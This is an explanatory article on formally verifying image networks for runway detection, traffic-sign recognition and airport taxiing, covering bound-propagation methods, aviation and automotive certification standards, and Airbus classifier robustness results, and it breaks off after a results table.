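# Formal verification of runway detection and traffic-sign recognition

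## What runway detectors and sign readers do, and what it means to verify them

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. The method comes from hardware and software engineering, where a proof can cover cases that testing would never reach. Since about 2017, researchers have applied it to neural networks, whose behaviour depends on weights fitted to examples during training. Their work includes runway detection, for aircraft that land with the help of a camera, and traffic-sign recognition, for cars. In both tasks, the network takes an image and outputs a fairly small set of numbers, which a vehicle or its driver may act on.

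### A landing and a road sign

An airliner six kilometres short of the runway, on the usual glide slope of about 3 degrees, is roughly 330 metres up, and a camera in its nose photographs the ground ahead. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a public collection of simulated landing images, covers the approach from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the landing threshold, the line that marks the start of the runway. The images measure 1024 by 1024 pixels and span 60 degrees, so a runway 45 metres wide is about 7 pixels across at the start of the approach and about 140 at the end. The same network has to find a sliver at first and a broad trapezoid a little over a minute later.

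The processing has three stages. First, a network draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the runway. The software then crops the image around that box, and a second network estimates the positions of particular points in the crop, typically the runway's four corners. Finally, the software uses ordinary geometry, without machine learning, to calculate the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the runway) from those points. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this type that the Swiss company Daedalean studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its final output is the aircraft's deviation from the glide slope, much like what a radio landing system shows a pilot.

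Their hazard analysis lists failures of a system that only advises a pilot flying by day in good visibility. They rate a failure to find the runway Minor, because the pilot can land by eye. They rate wrong guidance without a warning Major, because the guidance looks right until the pilot checks it against the view outside. Without a pilot to make that check, the aircraft would follow the wrong guidance.

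Traffic-sign recognition is simpler than runway detection. When a car passes a speed-limit sign, a detector draws a box around the sign and a classifier assigns the cropped image to a category. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) covers only the classifier. Its smallest images are 30 by 30 pixels in three colours, or 2,700 input numbers. The classifier outputs 43 scores, one for each class of German sign in the dataset, and picks the class with the highest score. If it classifies a 30 sign as an 80, a car that acts on the result speeds up where children may be crossing. The opposite error could make the car brake hard in fast traffic.

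### Classifying, detecting, locating

Classification assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories. It also has uses at airports. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) studies an Airbus prototype that sorts crops from taxiing videos into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The condition to prove is easy to write down, since the correct category must score higher than each of the others.

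A detector must also locate the object. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) represents a detector's output as a list of candidates, each with an "objectness" score and the four coordinates of a box. The score is the model's probability that the candidate contains an object. A box can be slightly off and still be useful, so the condition needs a tolerance. The paper defines it using intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover.

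Keypoint location requires more precision than drawing a box, since a box that is one pixel too wide only leaves some grass in the crop. In *LARD*, the predecessor of the collection above, Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) label each runway with eight numbers, the pixel coordinates of its four corners. They concede that corners are a delicate choice, because something may hide a corner from view and the position estimate is sensitive to small errors. For example, if the runway is 7 pixels wide at six kilometres and the software judged distance from that width alone, a one-pixel error would shift the estimate by roughly 15 per cent, or close to a kilometre.

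### Turning a requirement into something provable

Nobody can prove the requirement "find the runway whenever there is one" as it stands, because a proof needs a precise description of the allowed inputs, and no formula picks out the pixel arrays that show a runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, identify the missing piece as a mathematical model that relates the aircraft's position to the image the camera would record there. In most work, researchers avoid this problem by starting from one real or simulated image and studying what happens when it changes slightly.

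The statement to be proved is the specification. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, write it as a pair of conditions, one that fixes a region of inputs and one that the output must satisfy for every input in that region. An input that lies in the region and breaks the output condition is a counterexample. Here the region is a perturbation set, all the altered versions of one image that the proof is to cover. If the output stays acceptable on the whole set, the network has local robustness at that image. For a classifier N and an original image x₀ with label c, this means

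N(x)_c − N(x)_i > 0 for every other class i and every image x in the perturbation set around x₀.

One of Postovan and Erașcu's files, for example, concerns a test image of class 38 and lets each of its 2,700 input values change by up to 10 grey levels. The last value is 24, so its limits are 14 and 34. The file also includes the negation of the desired property, namely that some other class scores at least as high as class 38. The verification tool searches for an image that satisfies all these conditions. If it finds one, that image is a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved local robustness.

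Zhang and colleagues define the label c as whatever label the network gives the original image, so their property requires only that the network be consistent. A network that mistakes a 30 sign for an 80 sign, and keeps doing so under every small change, satisfies it. Elboher and colleagues avoid this by starting only from images that the network classifies correctly.

A network can have this property at a chosen few images, but it can have it at every possible image only if it gives them all the same label. Suppose we morph a 30 sign into an 80 sign in steps smaller than the permitted change. If each image had to share its label with its near neighbours, both signs would get the same label. A network that tells them apart must therefore change its label somewhere between them, and it is useful to check whether this happens too close to images that matter.

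A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes return "unknown" for a true property. For a safety argument, a false proof is much worse than an "unknown", which only means more work.

### Noise, brightness and contrast

Three perturbation sets recur in the field. In the formulas, x₀ is the original image and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. The last column gives the number of values that can vary freely for a 30-by-30 colour crop.

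| Set | Images it contains | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | every x with x₀ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x₀ᵢ + ε for each pixel i | 2,700 |
| Brightness | xᵢ = x₀ᵢ + b for all i, with −β ≤ b ≤ β | 1 |
| Contrast | xᵢ = c · x₀ᵢ for all i, with 1 − γ ≤ c ≤ 1 + γ | 1 |

Elboher and colleagues use a variant of contrast that multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed mean grey μ by c, so that xᵢ = μ + c(x₀ᵢ − μ). Pixel scales also differ. Postovan and Erașcu use grey levels from 0 to 255, so their ε of 10 is equivalent to about 0.04 in other work that uses pixel values between 0 and 1.

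Noise is the hardest of these to verify, mostly because of the geometry. The brightness set is a line segment in the space of images. Along a segment, the output of a network built from the usual piecewise-linear parts is a chain of straight pieces, which a program can in principle trace from end to end. The noise set is a box with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, and it contains the entire brightness segment of the same size. A proof for noise at a given level therefore also covers brightness at that level, but the reverse does not hold.

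Noise can affect even a single neuron more than a brightness change of the same size. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Noise of size ε can move that sum by as much as ε times the sum of the absolute weights, because each pixel can shift in whichever direction does the most harm. A brightness change shifts every pixel by the same amount, so the effects of positive and negative weights offset each other. For example, if half of the 2,700 weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, a brightness change of 10 grey levels leaves the sum unchanged, while noise of 10 grey levels can move it by 270.

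Elboher and colleagues exploit the small dimension by adding a single input neuron for b, connected to every pixel with weight 1, to handle brightness. For contrast they use a single input neuron for c. An existing verifier can then treat either problem as noise on one number. The team also found its taxiing classifier considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. Cohen and colleagues report a similar gap for a small runway detector. Their best method certified 97.2 per cent of boxes at a noise level of 0.0004 and 94.4 per cent at a brightness level of 0.004, which is ten times larger. Such figures may reflect the network's fragility under noise, overly pessimistic estimates by the verifier, or both.

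### A proof small enough to do by hand

Most networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. Take a network with one input and two such neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

The property to prove is f(x) ≤ 1.1. A sketch of f shows that this is true, since f rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and then stays at 1. Nobody can sketch a function of 2,700 variables, so a verifier has to work with bounds.

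The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, called interval bound propagation when it is applied to a network layer by layer. It tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. The first neuron receives x + 1, which lies in [0, 2], and outputs something in [0, 2]. The second receives x, which lies in [−1, 1], and outputs something in [0, 1]. Their difference is at most 2 − 0 = 2. Since 2 is more than 1.1, the attempt fails. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it combines the first neuron's output at x = 1 with the second neuron's output at some x ≤ 0, even though x must be the same for both.

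Linear bounds preserve each neuron's dependence on the shared input x. They bound the neuron's output above and below with linear functions of x instead of fixed numbers. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the standard method. Let l and u be the lower and upper limits on a neuron's input z. If l is at least 0, ReLU leaves z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. In either case a single line is exact. If l < 0 < u, z can have either sign, and the neuron is called unstable. The upper line then joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line is αz, where the slope α may be any number from 0 to 1.

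In the toy network the first neuron is decided, so ReLU(x + 1) is just x + 1. The second is undecided. Because f subtracts it, an upper bound on f needs the line below it, which gives

f(x) ≤ x + 1 − αx.

With α = 0, the flat line, the right-hand side is x + 1. Its largest value is again 2, so the proof fails here too. The bound peaks at x = 1, which makes that input a possible counterexample. Running the real network there gives f(1) = 1, so it is not a real one.

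We can now split the problem at x = 0. On the left half, x is never positive, so the second neuron outputs 0 and f(x) = x + 1, which is at most 1. On the right half, x is never negative, so the second neuron outputs x and f(x) = x + 1 − x = 1. The two halves cover every allowed input, and f(x) stays below 1.1 on both, which proves the property.

The split works only with the linear bookkeeping. Plain intervals still give 2 − 0 = 2 on the right half because they cannot cancel x against x. They would give a tight enough bound only after cutting the right half into ten slices of width 0.1, and doing that for every input of a 2,700-dimensional image is infeasible.

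Setting α = 1 also proves the bound f(x) ≤ 1, and it takes less computation because no split is needed. Any slope from 0.9 upwards would work. For this reason, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced the CROWN method, lets the bounding lines adapt to each neuron.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

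A good slope is not always enough. If the network is changed to g(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x), the true maximum on the same range is 0.5, and both neurons are now undecided. The upper line for the first neuron is 0.75(x + 1), so the bound is 0.75(x + 1) − 2αx, and no choice of α brings its peak below 0.75. A property such as g(x) ≤ 0.6 is therefore true but cannot be proved from this bound without a split. Splitting once at x = 0 lowers the bound to exactly 0.5.

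### Branch and bound, and what it costs

Repeating this procedure on a large network gives branch and bound, a loop that Zhang and colleagues describe. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound satisfies the property, verification is complete. If not, the verifier runs the network on the suspect input, and a real violation ends the search with a counterexample. If the violation was a false alarm, the verifier picks an undecided neuron and creates two subproblems, one where that neuron's input is non-negative and one where it is negative. The neuron is exactly linear within each subproblem, so it no longer adds error to the bound. The verifier then repeats the loop on both subproblems.

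They illustrate it with a two-input network whose output plus 2.5 must not fall below zero. The first lower bound is −2.1, but this is a false alarm because the suspect input satisfies the condition. Splitting the input region in half gives two more false alarms. Of the four quarters, two have a bound of +0.4, so the condition holds there. A third has a bound of −0.3, which is another false alarm. The fourth has a bound of −1.4, and its suspect input breaks the condition, so the search stops.

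The method is sound because the bounds are sound and the subproblems together cover every case. It is complete because a network has finitely many neurons, so the verifier can eventually split all the undecided ones, leaving only linear problems, which can be solved exactly.

The search can be slow because k undecided neurons can produce up to 2^k subproblems, about a thousand for 10 neurons and about a million billion for 50. A single round of bounds takes little computation by comparison. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that this computation is proportional to the number of weights in the network, and that a bound stays sound however loose it is. Good bounds and a clever choice of neuron usually keep the search far below the worst case, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all of them.

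Noise makes this worse because it widens the range of each neuron's input the most, and wider ranges mean that more neurons straddle zero. Loose bounds in early layers then feed into later ones. In Cohen and colleagues' runway experiments, interval bound propagation through the network certified no boxes at the noise levels they report, while CROWN certified most of them at the smallest level.

Searching subproblems in a good order can also help a verifier find a counterexample sooner. Zhang and colleagues visit the most suspicious subproblems first and report speedups of up to 80 times on small image classifiers, with the largest gains where a counterexample exists. When the property is true, the verifier can't stop early because it has to rule out a counterexample in every branch.

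All of this reasoning assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a verifier's theoretical soundness may therefore not hold for the deployed network, and notes that some of the solvers behind "sound and complete" tools use heuristics that can break soundness. Ladner and colleagues met the same difficulty when organising a competition. A counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid in one software environment and invalid in another, so they specified a reference environment but did not claim that its results hold universally. Rounding is much less likely to affect a property that holds with a comfortable margin than one that barely holds.

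### A score, a proof and a probability

Elboher and colleagues' classifier labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3 per cent. This result is useful because the images are realistic, but it covers only those images and does not show how the classifier would respond if any of them changed slightly.

A local robustness proof covers infinitely many altered versions of one image, including the worst one, which no amount of sampling could do. But the proof applies only around the image chosen. Elboher and colleagues verify only around the 1,145 images that the network classified correctly, so even a perfect robustness result would leave the other 197 misclassified. The percentage of images "proved robust" and the percentage "classified correctly" measure different things, so a reader who sees 95 per cent in a table needs to know which one it is.

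A statistical guarantee applies to a distribution, the whole population of images from which the system's inputs come. Conformal prediction, for example, uses held-out examples to decide how much to enlarge a predicted box so that it contains the runway with a chosen average probability. Unlike a local proof, such a guarantee covers images that nobody has collected yet. But it allows some failures, and even if the average is 95 per cent, most of the failures could occur at one difficult airport. The guarantee also no longer holds when the inputs stop resembling the population it was based on, so Balduzzi and colleagues give their landing system a separate component to detect unfamiliar images.

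A proof around one image gives no information about any image outside its perturbation set, which can exclude even images that look the same to a person. Shifting a speed-limit sign sideways by one pixel, for example, changes pixels along the edges of the black digits from dark to light, by perhaps 200 grey levels. The largest noise level in Postovan and Erașcu's benchmark is 15, so a proof at that level does not cover the shifted sign.

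The same goes for the next frame of a landing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses a cone of aircraft positions and angles in front of the runway to define the operational design domain of runway detection, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. In Bougacha and colleagues' version, the cone allows 3 degrees to either side, so it is more than 600 metres wide at six kilometres. Each local proof is for one picture, taken from one point in that cone.

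## Why learned perception is hard to certify

A certification authority has to make a single decision that covers the whole approach cone. Authorities have made decisions of this kind about ordinary flight software for decades, but their method requires a written specification of what the software should do. The first difficulty in certifying learned perception is meeting that requirement.

### Requirements, code and tests

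The usual standard for flight software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C. US and European regulators accept the standard as a way to show compliance.

Developers write high-level requirements for the software based on what the aircraft needs. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough that a programmer can write the code without further information. Reviewers check that every requirement leads to some code and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement. Testers derive test cases from the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests executed. If the tests never reached some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

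A rule might sound a horn if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not down. One test in which the horn sounds executes every statement. Adding a second test in which the horn stays silent covers both outcomes of the decision. The strictest criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, requires three tests (low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up) because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

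### Where a network breaks the chain

Nobody can write the low-level requirement for detecting a runway because there is no definition of a runway in terms of pixels. An engineer might begin with "a pale trapezoid with white stripes, wider at the bottom", but that excludes snow-covered runways and includes some roads, and each correction creates new exceptions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concedes in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

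Engineers can still write a testable performance requirement, such as finding the runway in 99 per cent of images taken under stated conditions, but this does not specify what a programmer should implement. Instead, training produces a file of weights that determine how the network processes an image. A reviewer can trace the code that does the network's arithmetic to a requirement, but cannot trace an individual weight, such as 0.0137, to one.

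Some aviation networks avoid this problem. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) study collision avoidance, where a very large table lists the right advice for each combination of distance, angle and time. They train a network to reproduce the table in less memory, compare the two at every grid point, and store the entries that the network gets wrong in a small backup table, which the software checks first. In their best designs, the network reproduces at least 97 per cent of the entries and the backup table supplies the rest. The comparison doesn't cover the space between grid points, but it tests the network against a complete specification. Traffic-sign recognition has no such table of right answers, and a 30-by-30 colour crop of a sign can take 256^2700 different values, a number with about 6,500 digits.

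Structural coverage has the opposite defect, since a network passes it too easily. The program runs the same loops for every image, so one image executes every statement. The only decision in a ReLU layer is whether a number is negative, and with thousands of neurons, one image will normally produce both outcomes. Because that decision has a single condition, any one image will normally satisfy even the strictest coverage criterion. Tracking each neuron's sign separately doesn't help either, because 1,000 neurons have 2^1000 (about 10^301) possible sign patterns, too many to test.

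The remaining problem is unintended function. In ordinary software, a traceability review or coverage figures can reveal unexplained code, and a developer can delete it. A network may have learned to find runways by an accidental feature of its training images, and nothing in its code would show this. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that test data alone can't readily distinguish such a network from one that has learned something general.

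One study breaks the internal activity of a network that locates runway corners into 512 recurring patterns. It labels a pattern "content" if it behaves similarly across the four image sources in the LARD 2.0 collection, and "style" if it does not. The network's final layer places almost all its weight on the content patterns, which is decent evidence that the network does not depend on the look of one simulator. But an accidental cue that all four sources share, such as a runway that always sits near the middle of the picture, would also count as content.

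### Assurance levels and three billion hours

Authorities decide how much of this evidence to demand based on the harm a failure could do. Safety engineers classify each failure condition by its worst credible effect, and the class determines a probability target and a design assurance level (DAL). The table gives the usual values for large aircraft. The last column, derived in the next paragraphs, is the failure-free experience needed to support the target by testing alone.

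| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Structural coverage | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | modified condition/decision | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | decision | 30 million |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | statement | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | none | 3,000 |
| E | No safety effect | none | none | none |

Small aircraft have looser targets. For the lightest class of single-engined aeroplane, FAA guidance accepts 10⁻⁶ per hour even for a catastrophic failure.

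Suppose that a failure occurs at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). At 95 per cent confidence, we can reject any rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the lowest rate that the record can support is

λ ≈ 3/n.

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log them. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network arguably resets the count to zero, since the earlier hours were logged with different weights.

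Counting landings is also impractical. Valentin and colleagues put the world's commercial traffic at roughly forty million flights a year. If a landing camera had to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per landing, it would have to fly on all of them for 75 years without a failure. By comparison, a test with no errors on 3,000 independent images supports an error rate of one in a thousand.

DO-178C does not require developers to estimate how often software will fail, because its drafters did not trust any available method for predicting this. Instead, the software level determines how much work developers must do and document, with 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Much of that work examines things a neural network does not have, and the network's failure rate still cannot be established.

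### What the rest of the aircraft can contribute

The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, such as following wrong guidance into the ground, not to each component. Suppose a network gives badly wrong runway corners on one landing in 10,000, and a separate check misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, wrong guidance gets through on one landing in ten million. Tests could support the first rate with 30,000 landings without a badly wrong output, and the second with 3,000 wrong outputs if the check catches them all. Supporting the combined rate directly would take 30 million landings without wrong guidance getting through.

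The main weakness of adding a second check or network is that it may not fail independently of the first. Fog that misleads the network may also mislead a check that uses the same camera, and two networks trained on the same images tend to fail on the same inputs.

The usual rules for aircraft systems let designers build a level A function from two independent items, each developed to level B. EASA's concept paper rules out such reductions in level for items inside a machine-learning component, and the agency says it will initially accept no such items at level A or B.

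Having a pilot check the network's guidance affects the required assurance level more than adding a second network does. Balduzzi and colleagues rate wrong guidance as Major, assuming that a pilot checks it. That rating corresponds to level C, which is within EASA's initial limit. If the same network steered the aircraft with nobody watching, it could cause a Catastrophic failure, which would put it outside that limit.

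### The aviation documents

EASA's concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024) is the most detailed of the aviation texts. It is guidance, not law, though EASA may refer to it in an individual certification project. It covers systems that assist a person, such as a landing display, and systems that act under a person's oversight, such as a supervised automatic landing. Waller's presentation for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists visual landing among its concrete use cases.

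The paper replaces part of the broken chain with "learning assurance". Developers still write requirements for the component, but much of the scrutiny moves to the data and training. They must define the operational design domain (ODD), show that their images represent it, and keep the training, validation and test sets separate.

On generalisation, applicants must provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and then verify them on the test set. Such a bound limits the gap G between the error during training and the error to expect in service. One classical version in the paper is

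G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training images, δ is the tolerated probability that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings this type of network could fit. For d = 1,000,000, which is modest for an image network, keeping the gap below one percentage point takes about 125 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to use with large networks, and allows bounds based on test data instead. A standard one (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the same one-point margin at 95 per cent confidence from about 15,000 independent test images. That is feasible, but a margin of one point is a very long way from 10⁻⁹.

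The EASA paper distinguishes two properties that researchers often call by the same name. Stability means that ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the output, and applicants must verify it over the whole operational design domain (ODD). Robustness means acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions, including snow, fog, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks. Local robustness, as the research literature uses the term, is mostly closer to EASA's stability. The perturbation size must also be representative of the ODD, so a team cannot simply pick the largest noise level its verifier can handle.

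EASA lists formal methods under its robustness objective as a "promising" means of compliance, but notes that they currently seem limited to local evaluations. It suggests using them to search for damaging inputs, which developers can then add to the training data. It uses stronger language about a later step, when engineers convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer. The engineers must show that the conversion has not harmed the properties they verified, and EASA expects this to need specific methods, such as formal ones.

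Under the paper's approach, applicants guard against unintended behaviour by checking afterwards that their verification was complete. Performance tests, for instance, must cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 1,125 pairings, compared with almost ten million full combinations. This is a sensible compromise, but the tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet surface and a steep angle.

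EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent. The agency still described it as proposed in September.

Binding rules are further off. EASA published its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 in November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which calls for an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but does not specify how to demonstrate it. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, EASA's replies were still pending in September, and a second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed robustness testing among the evidence it has in mind. It also said authorities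 should ask how the applicant verified generalisation and robustness, but it did not mention formal methods.

Industry is writing its own standard, to be numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, through a joint working group of EUROCAE and the US engineering society SAE. It is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for software. Christensen and colleagues, who call it AS6983, still described it as forthcoming in 2026, so applicants have no settled requirements for robustness, generalisation or proof. They describe an earlier safety argument that mapped formal verification results to the planned objectives, but it was for a collision-avoidance network whose specification was a table.

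The FAA has given less detail. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) sets out principles and planned work. It distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and it favours starting with low-risk uses and building on industry standards. It sets no acceptance criteria for robustness or generalisation and does not require formal methods, so an American applicant has to negotiate much of this case by case.

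### The road documents

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Newer standards cover other hazards. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding.

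A hazard's ASIL rating can depend heavily on whether drivers could avoid the harm. A hazard with the worst severity and the highest exposure gets ASIL D if fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, but only ASIL B if at least 99 per cent could. A misread sign that only changes a number on the dashboard therefore rates much lower than one that makes the car accelerate.

For software, ISO 26262 relies on requirements, traceability and structural coverage, so applying it to trained networks raises the same problems as applying DO-178C. It recommends but does not require formal verification of software units at ASIL C and D. Its numerical target for ASIL D, below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, applies to random hardware failures. The 2018 edition does not specify how a trained network should generalise or respond to altered images.

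A camera can also misread a sign while every part works as designed. For example, it might mistake the speed sticker on the back of a lorry for a road sign. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such fault-free hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, reduce the known ones, and then drive and simulate enough to argue that few unknown ones remain. That argument covers robustness and generalisation, but the standard sets no fixed threshold for either. Proof can serve as evidence, but the standard does not require it. The 3/n rule also applies to the search for unknown hazards, so a long drive without surprises supports only a limited claim about rare ones.

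ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Under the specification, developers should set requirements for robustness and generalisation and collect evidence for both, from the data through to operation. They choose the methods, formal or otherwise, and defend the choice in a safety argument. The specification prescribes no noise level or minimum share of proved images.

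### The pass mark for reading speed limits

The EU's rules on intelligent speed assistance are the only laws that require direct testing of speed-limit recognition. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required this system in all new cars since July 2024. It shows the driver the speed limit and, when the car exceeds it, either warns the driver or reduces power. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator and can switch it off.

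Under the test procedure in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958, testers drive the car on public roads in towns, in the country and on motorways, and compare the speed limit it displays with the real one. The display must be correct for at least 90 per cent of the total distance, so a car could show the wrong limit for 40 kilometres of a 400-kilometre drive and still pass.

Measuring by distance gives more weight to long, easy stretches. A 300-metre zone outside a school makes up less than a tenth of one per cent of such a drive, so misreading its sign hardly affects the score. The manufacturer may also combine the camera with a digital map, and then the result does not show how well the sign classifier works alone. The procedure includes no test of small changes to the image of a given sign, no statistical bound on performance elsewhere and no formal proof.

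The 90 per cent requirement is defensible here because the driver remains responsible, can see the sign and can overrule the system. It would be far too low for a system that steered the car or landed an aircraft, and much harder to defend if a car obeyed the displayed limit with nobody checking.

### Who approves, and who is watching

An aircraft maker needs the authority's approval of the design before the aircraft can enter service, and a significant change to the software can require new approval. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, and the regulator acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. The EU requires type approval, so an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, using tests such as the one for speed assistance. The ISO standards are voluntary in both places, although carmakers often impose them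 on suppliers by contract.

Airline pilots train for the particular type of aircraft, practise failures in a simulator and follow procedures for cross-checking their instruments, whereas a driver may be in an unfamiliar rental car without having read the manual. Human supervision is therefore a stronger safeguard in the cockpit, but aviation authorities still ask for more evidence about the machine, mainly because a single failure can kill hundreds of people.

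Cars do have the advantage of numbers. Ten million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate 3 billion hours in 300 days. But this evidence becomes available only after the cars are on the road, and only if somebody records the misreadings.

### How much credit should a proof earn?

Regulators accept formal proof in principle. DO-333, RTCA's supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants replace some tests of conventional software with formal analysis. A 2023 report by EASA and the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*, extended the idea to neural networks. Its main example is a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part. One property to be proved is that the estimate does not jump when a sensor reading changes slightly.

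The argument for formal verification is that a proof covers the worst case inside the perturbation set, which testing does not. Proof suits the conversion step particularly well because the specification there is complete: given the same input, the converted network must match the original to within a stated tolerance, so there is no need to define a runway. Such a proof can't show that the original network was right, but it does rule out conversion errors larger than that tolerance.

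Sceptics reply that the provable properties are too unlike the real hazards to count for much in certification. Pilots worry about low sun and worn paint, while verification usually covers independent changes to single pixels. These changes can also be tiny. Cohen and colleagues certified most of their runway boxes at a noise level of 0.0004, which, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 as they usually do, is about a tenth of the smallest step an ordinary eight-bit image can record. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and scalable, even though those networks take only a handful of inputs, compared with the millions a camera supplies.

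At present, the sceptics have the stronger argument when the claim is "this system will find the runway". Larger and more realistic perturbation sets would narrow the gap, but the proofs would still cover only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images. Suppose a team draws 3,000 images at random from the operating conditions and proves local robustness around every one. By the 3/n rule, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the property fails at no more than one image in a thousand. Each proof covers its whole perturbation set, but extending the result to all other images is still a statistical inference. The team would need proofs around three billion images to lower the bound to one in a billion.

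## Two image classifiers for taxiing aircraft

Researchers have tried two different ways of building confidence in networks that classify images of the airport surface while an aircraft taxis. Elboher and colleagues tried to prove that the Airbus object classifier was locally robust around each image it classified correctly. A group led from the Technical University of Munich ran a second network alongside one that reads airport signs, as a check, but proved nothing about the sign-reading network.

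### What the Airbus proofs cover

The images come from Airbus's Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project, which collected video on 400 flights over two years. The researchers cut grey-scale crops of 224 by 224 pixels from the taxiing footage, each centred on one object, and shrank them to 32 by 32. The network therefore has 1,024 inputs, and it has about 8,000 ReLU neurons. Airbus does not intend to use this prototype in a product.

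For each image and perturbation set, the team used a verifier called Marabou to check whether any image in the set would be misclassified. They limited each query to a little over six hours and each image to 80 hours. In the noise and brightness tests, verification timed out for 48 of the 1,145 correctly classified images, and the counts below exclude them. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Largest change allowed | Images | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
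|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast 0.5 | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise 0.05 with brightness 0.4 | 1,097 | 69 | 533 | 495 |
| Noise 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The network is far less robust to noise than to the other perturbations. It withstands a brightness shift of half the full range on 87 per cent of the images, but Marabou could prove robustness to noise of 0.05, about 13 grey levels out of 255, on only 21 per cent. Marabou left 537 images undecided at that noise level, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 21 to 70 per cent. The result for noise of 0.1 is much less uncertain, because Marabou found counterexamples for three-quarters of the images.

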